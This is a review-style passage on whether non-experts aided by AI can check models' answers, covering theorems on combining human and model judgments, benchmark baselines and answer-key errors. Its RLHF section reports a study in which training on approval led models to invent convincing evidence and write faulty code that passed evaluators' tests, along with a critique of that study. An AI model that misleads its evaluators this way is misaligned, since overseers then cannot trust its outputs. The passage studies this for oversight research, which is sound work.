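AI agents did nearly all the work of this second review, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had an agent built on a different family of models check a larger sample. They acknowledge that the agents may have missed studies or misread statistics, and that models from different families can make similar mistakes. The review also excluded preprints, where much of the newest work appears. Still, it would take many extraction errors to turn a deficit of that size into a gain, and the 2024 review, which people carried out, also found a deficit.

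### Limits on combining two answers

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for combining a person's and a model's probabilities into one answer will sometimes do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless the rule essentially always follows the same one. The proof covers yes-or-no questions and assumes that both give calibrated probabilities, meaning that, for example, 70% of the answers they give a 70% probability are right.

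Following whoever is more confident can score below both the person and the model alone, even when both are calibrated. Suppose a person is 90% sure on half of the questions and 60% sure on the other half, and is right that often in each, so they score 75%. The model is 75% sure on every question and also scores 75%, but it gets everything right in the first half and only 50% right in the second. The rule chooses the person in the first half and the model in the second, so it scores 90% and 50%, or 70% overall. The model's confidence is accurate on average, but it is the same on every question, so the rule relies on the model in the half where it is weak.

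The theorem does allow one kind of collaboration, in which one side corrects only the other's obvious errors. For non-experts, this means overruling the model only on errors that anyone can recognise, such as a quotation that isn't in the source.

*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) summarises a related limit that Donahue and colleagues proved in 2022. In their framework, which compares error rates on each kind of question, combining people and a model can't beat the better of the two if one side does at least as well as the other on every kind. A strong model could easily do at least as well as non-experts on every kind of graduate-level science question.

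Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, try to calculate how much a person's errors can overlap with a model's before combining their answers stops helping. They measure the overlap by the correlation between errors, which is 0 when the mistakes are unrelated and 1 when both always fail on the same questions. They argue that on two-option questions, a rule that uses both answers and both confidence levels can beat the better of the two only if this correlation is below a threshold. The threshold is about 0.5 when both are right just over half the time, and it is lower with more options, by a factor of about 1.7 for four options.

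The same correlation can be calculated for Shi's raters. When people and a model are about equally accurate, it is close to *q₁* − *q₀*, people's accuracy on the questions the model gets right minus their accuracy on those it gets wrong. For unaided raters and Sonnet, it is about 0.39. For raters who saw Sonnet's candidates, it is about 0.62, close to the 0.60 that Shi and colleagues found between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's, so by this measure a panel of these raters was about as independent of Sonnet as Gemini was.

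The exact threshold deserves less confidence than the general idea. Guo and colleagues assume that the evidence behind each side's answer follows a bell curve with the same spread whichever answer is right. They restrict the simple version of their formula to accuracy near chance, but illustrate it with two sides that are each 80% accurate, giving a threshold of 0.8. Their fuller formula gives 3.2 in that case, which would rule nothing out because no correlation can exceed 1. In their test on thousands of pairings of people with image-recognition models, the average gain was 4.2% when the correlation was below the threshold and indistinguishable from zero when it was above. This supports the claim that shared errors limit the possible gain, at least for labelling pictures.

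Their result also covers only cases where a rule combines finished answers. The bound does not apply to people who talk with a model, because they may reach an answer that neither would have given alone, as some ChatBench participants did. Guo and colleagues add that badly overconfident language models violate the result's assumptions.

Scoring higher than both the person alone and the model alone isn't always the right goal, either. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a very unskilled person and a very inaccurate model can meet this standard by doing less badly together than either does alone. Researchers can also check it only afterwards, with an answer key, so it doesn't help a person decide whether to trust the model on the question in front of them. It also ignores how much work the improvement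 takes. An extra point of accuracy may take hours, as it could for participants who had up to four hours for a single question from Humanity's Last Exam.

### Training a model on human approval

How many errors people catch may also depend on how the developer trained the model. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of a model's replies, train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to get high scores from the reward model. Consultancy was meant to imitate the worst outcome of RLHF, a model that has learned to make wrong answers sound right.

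Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small, 7-billion-parameter models on two-option QuALITY questions and on programming problems. For QuALITY, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY stories and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two models. For programming, they rewarded models for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which resembled how people checked programs in a pilot study.

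They then hired people to judge outputs from before and after the training, without saying which was which. The 35 QuALITY evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes with the passage, the question and the model's argument for its answer. Ten computing or electronics students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

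| | Evaluators' error rate, before → after training | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward from judgments of QuALITY arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, reward from general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

(The right-hand column counts only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

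After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. Evaluators had only two possible verdicts, so not accepting a wrong output meant catching the error. As they approved more, *q₀* fell from 59% to 35% in the first row and from 70% to 52% in the last. An error rate of 58.5% on two-option questions is higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

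The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs and wrote slightly more tests after the model's training than before, so they hadn't become careless. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of them, depending on the task, not just for a few gullible people. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, such as economic statistics that weren't in the passage, and contradicted itself less often. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the student evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on actual correctness instead, it became more accurate and misled evaluators much less often.

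Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found problems in the code that make the training unrealistic. The program cut the QuALITY stories so short that, in 86% to 88% of cases, the model being trained did not have enough text to find the right answer. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story. A model trained this way can hardly learn to be right, and can earn more reward only by arguing more persuasively. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

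Chandna and colleagues reran the QuALITY training with the general reward model, using a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. They didn't fully isolate the cause. When they kept the newer model and the step-by-step reasoning but restored the cuts to the stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model, the reasoning or both must also have made some difference. They didn't rerun the other two setups. The original team told them that limiting the information was deliberate, since real evaluators can't read everything either, although the original paper doesn't mention this.

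The criticism concerns how the model came to be misleading, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation. People with the passage in front of them did accept far more wrong answers from a model that had learned to argue well but not to answer correctly. It is uncertain how far ordinary training has this effect on models that have the information to answer correctly. The same critics accept that optimising for approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions.

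## How much of the distance to experts is closed

A gain of 20 points means more when experts are 25 points ahead than when they are 60 ahead. The share of the gap closed takes this into account:

gap closed = (assisted − unaided) / (expert − unaided).

The share of the distance closed is 0% if the help doesn't change accuracy, 100% if assisted people match the experts, and above 100% if they beat the experts. It is negative if the help lowers accuracy, as it did when members of the public used chatbots to name medical conditions.

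Correcting for lucky guesses doesn't change the share of the distance closed, because the correction subtracts the same amount from the unaided, assisted and expert scores and divides them by the same number. A two-option test can therefore be compared with a four-option one, provided that all three scores in each study come from the same format.

### The results side by side

The last column of the table shows how much of the gap people would have closed by copying the model's answers.

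| Questions | Unaided | Assisted | Expert reference | Gap closed | Gap closed by copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, individuals | 57.2% | 75.4% | 90% | 55% | 26% |
| MMLU, majority vote weighted by confidence | 66.0% | 78.0% | 90% | 50% | −2% |
| Timed QuALITY, individuals | 48.6% | 76.8% | 93.5% | 63% | 41% |
| Timed QuALITY, majority vote weighted by confidence | 50.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% | 83% | 39% |
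| QuALITY debates, story hidden from the judge | 60% | 88% | 89% to 100% | 70% to 97% | 81% to 112% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | 132% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 150% | 149% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | at most 78% | at least 151% |

The first four rows come from Bowman and colleagues, the debates from Khan and colleagues, and the biology tests from Zhang and colleagues. The copying column uses the model's best score alone for Bowman's experiment, GPT-4-Turbo's score with the story for the debates, and the average model's score for the pathogen test. For molecular biology it uses 49.2%, apparently the best model's score.

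The molecular biology row gives limits because Zhang and colleagues show the unaided score only in a chart. The help closed at most 78% of the gap, which assumes unaided people scored zero. A higher unaided score would lower that share and raise the share closed by copying.

In 2022, people who questioned the assistant closed about twice as much of the MMLU gap as they would have by copying its answers. On the pathogen test, participants closed 150% of the gap, nearly three times the MMLU figure, but copying an average model would have closed 149%. The pathogen result is therefore no evidence that participants contributed anything the model lacked.

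An assisted majority vote should be compared with an unaided majority vote. On MMLU, the assisted vote closed 50% of the gap between the unaided vote and the experts. Measured from the average unaided individual, it would seem to close 63%, because voting alone raised unaided accuracy by nearly 9 points. On timed QuALITY, voting barely helped unaided people, because each had read too little of the story to contribute much.

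Bowman and colleagues left out one very strong participant from each group. This affects the share of the gap closed less than the raw gain, because someone already close to expert level reduces both the average gain and the average gap. If the assistant had made no difference to those two people's scores, including them would lower the individual figures from 55% to 53% on MMLU and from 63% to 61% on QuALITY.

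### How good the expert scores are

The 90% expert score for MMLU is a rough estimate by Hendrycks and colleagues. Assisted individuals closed 80% of the gap if a committee of specialists would score 80%, but 48% if it would score 95%. "About half" is therefore a reasonable summary only if one accepts the 90% estimate.

Pang and colleagues measured the expert reference for QuALITY, but their "experts" were crowd workers whose only advantage over Bowman's participants was having read the text. Closing this gap means making up for 15 to 30 minutes of reading, and a model that can find the right passage is well suited to that.

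The 93.5% comes from a vote, so it is a better comparison for Bowman's voting result than for the individual one. Single readers probably score lower than three readers voting, so 63% likely understates what assisted individuals achieved. The 93.5% also measures agreement between readers, because Pang and colleagues counted the majority answer of earlier readers and the question's writer as correct. That answer differed from the writer's own on about 4% of the questions they collected. Careful people may disagree on some of the 6.5% of questions that the new readers got "wrong".

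No closely comparable expert score exists for the hidden-story debates. The 89% that Khan and colleagues cite matches the accuracy of the vote by Pang's readers on the hard half of QuALITY, but those readers chose among four options, while the debate judges chose between two. Khan and colleagues used only questions that earlier readers had all answered correctly, so new readers would probably score between 89% and 100%. That would mean the debates closed between 70% and 97% of the gap.

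Specialists answered the biology questions, but with a much shorter time limit than the non-experts had. If the longer limit had raised the specialists' scores by 10 points, the non-experts would have closed 83% of the gap instead of 132% on the virology test, and 101% instead of 150% on the pathogen test. Nobody knows whether more time would have helped the specialists that much, but a claim that non-experts surpassed them shouldn't depend on a difference in time limits.

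The biology figures are also unstable because the gap between unaided non-experts and experts is small, only 17 points on the virology test. Raising the expert score by 5 points, roughly one standard error for a score of 22% on 60 questions, changes the share of the gap closed to 102%, and lowering it by 5 points changes the share to 187%. Dividing by such a small gap makes ordinary noise look like a large difference between studies.

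### How GPQA Diamond was selected distorts its baselines

No experiment has yet measured both assisted non-experts and specialists on GPQA. Researchers who try this will probably use the Diamond subset. *GPQA Diamond* (2026), an anonymous leaderboard page on insidejob.pages.dev, describes the subset as the 198 questions that both specialist checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

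This rule makes the questions look harder for non-experts and easier for experts than they are, because some checkers got a question right by luck and some non-experts got one wrong that they would usually get right. If specialists had a 65% chance of answering each question in the full set correctly, two of them would both be right on 42% of the questions. Those two would score 100% on the selected questions, but a new specialist would still score 65%.

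Real questions differ in difficulty, so new experts should score somewhere between 65% and 100% on Diamond. The leaderboard page gives 69.7% for experts with doctorates, which fits, though an anonymous page is weak evidence for the exact number. New non-experts should do better than the original non-expert checkers, whose mistakes helped to select the questions. A study that took its baselines from the original checkers would overstate the gap between experts and non-experts and understate the share of it that AI help closes. Recruiting new experts and non-experts and giving them the same questions would avoid this.

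### Errors in the answer keys

Errors in an answer key lower the scores of people who know the right answers. If 5% of the key is wrong, a specialist who answers every question correctly scores about 95%, and a non-expert who correctly overrules the model on one of those questions is marked wrong.

Bowman and colleagues found recurring formatting errors in MMLU during their pilots. MMLU's maintainers fixed the most systematic ones, and the experiment used the corrected August 2022 version. Chang and colleagues later still had to remove faulty questions from their MMLU sample.

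Errors in the answer key matter little when a model gets a third of the questions wrong, but when it gets only 5% wrong, they could account for much of its measured error. People who "failed to correct" the model on questions with a wrong key may have been right to keep its answer.

The selection process for Humanity's Last Exam could have concentrated wrong answer keys. Phan and colleagues kept only questions that the leading models got wrong. A question with a wrong key almost always passes that filter, because a model that answers it correctly doesn't match the key. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 3% of the submitted questions had wrong keys and that models correctly answered 80% of the sound ones. The filter would remove most of the sound questions and almost none of the faulty ones, raising the share with wrong keys from 3% to about 13%. The reviewers with graduate training who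 then checked the remaining questions would catch some of these errors, but they would start from that higher share.

### Models that score above the experts

The best models score far above specialists on GPQA Diamond. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard from a company that tests models, ranked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on September 1, 2026, with 95.45%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because the scores have saturated. LLM Reference, a site that collects results from elsewhere, lists a best score of 96.4%. Gemini 4 Argon is first in its ranking, with a result from an October 2026 run by the research organisation Epoch AI.

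Developers have an interest in reporting high scores, but when Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA figures with independent runs for models released between 2023 and 2025, most agreed closely. The figures from Vals AI and the October run don't depend on the developers.

A non-expert who copied the answers of a model that scores 95.45% on GPQA Diamond, without needing to understand any of the questions, would appear to close about 198% of the gap between the original baselines of 34% for skilled non-experts and 65% for specialists. With the specialists' corrected score of 74%, the figure would be 154%.

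The same reversal appears in biology. The virology test's developers, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that the leading reasoning model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions within their own specialities.

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs independent tests of AI models, combines several of those tests into an overall index. Its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists GPQA Diamond and the original Humanity's Last Exam as legacy evaluations. The current index includes a separate set called HLE-Diamond.

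When the model scores higher than the experts, non-experts can beat the experts by copying its answers, so beating them proves little. A figure of 150% could come from people who checked the model's answers carefully and rejected the bad ones, or from people who accepted nearly everything. Comparing it with the gap closed by copying helps to tell these apart, but a researcher who wants to know whether people can supervise the model also needs to know what they did on the questions it got wrong.

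### Questions on which the model still errs

A new experiment needs a question set with enough model errors for people to find. A model that scores 95.45% on GPQA Diamond gets 9 of the 198 questions wrong. Suppose researchers want to test whether some form of help raises the share of a model's errors that people correct from 20% to 40%. If two groups each answer every question once, the researchers would need about 80 errors for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take about 1,600 questions with a model that is right 95% of the time, or about 220 with one that is right 64% of the time.

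Question sets of the second kind still exist. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests models on 161 questions about scientific images and gives them tools for running code and inspecting the pictures. As of November 6, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score, answering 103 questions (64%) correctly on all three attempts. Models often got questions wrong even after inspecting the images at length, and more inspection didn't reliably help. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60%, compared with 59% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

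Artificial Analysis also found that models solved similar numbers of questions but the top scorers were far more consistent across attempts. This would matter to a non-expert, because asking again in a new chat exposes only the errors that vary between attempts. Researchers would have to test people with and without scientific training on these questions to use them for sandwiching.

Recall of facts is another weak point. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that this model had the best result on a test of knowledge and hallucination (making things up), with a score of 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. The score is not a percentage of right answers, but it leaves plenty of room for improvement. The help that worked best for fact-checkers, showing them quotations they could compare with the claim, also suits factual questions.

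Researchers should sample whatever questions arise in a field where the model often errs, including those it gets right. If they collected only questions the model had already got wrong, participants could do well by rejecting every answer, which would show nothing about their ability to tell good answers from bad ones. Such a set would also tend to include more questions with wrong answer keys, for the same reason that Humanity's Last Exam could.

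### Answers that don't depend on one expert

If a model outscores individual specialists, one specialist's judgment isn't enough to determine whether its answer is wrong. The answer key has to come from stronger evidence, such as a calculation, an experiment with a known outcome, or the judgment of several specialists who work without a time limit and explain their reasoning to one another. The specialists whose accuracy serves as the reference shouldn't be the people who wrote the key.

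Rechecking the questions on which a strong model disagrees with the answer key, as Chang and colleagues do, is an efficient way to find errors in the key. It misses questions where the model and the key give the same wrong answer, and these make the model look more accurate than it is. Rechecking a random sample of the questions on which they agree would give an estimate of how often this happens.

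### Experts who also have the model

The biology study gave the model to non-experts but not to experts, so its figures combine the effect of having the model with the effect of lacking training. Judging whether models let people do without specialists requires knowing how well specialists would do with the same tools. For example, if experts with the models had scored a hypothetical 60% on the pathogen test, the non-experts would have closed 62% of the gap instead of 150%.

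This is closer to the original idea of sandwiching than comparing assisted non-experts with unassisted experts. In the full procedure Bowman and colleagues describe, the non-experts try to get good performance out of the model, and the experts then compare the result with what the model does under their own careful supervision. Bowman and colleagues used an answer key instead of experts, and acknowledged that they therefore could not measure the best performance an expert could have got from the model.

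Experts with a model may not beat the model alone either. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people tended to lower the AI's performance when it was better than they were, and on some of these questions the model is better than the specialists. If specialists with the model, enough time and a reason to try still can't improve on its answers, the questions can't measure what specialist knowledge adds, and researchers need harder ones.

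Non-experts should be tested under the conditions in which people would really have to rely on a model. Bowman's participants saw the right answer after every question, but for later experiments Bowman and colleagues proposed letting people practise on a different task from the one they are tested on. Participants would then have to decide without an answer key when a method was reliable enough to trust.
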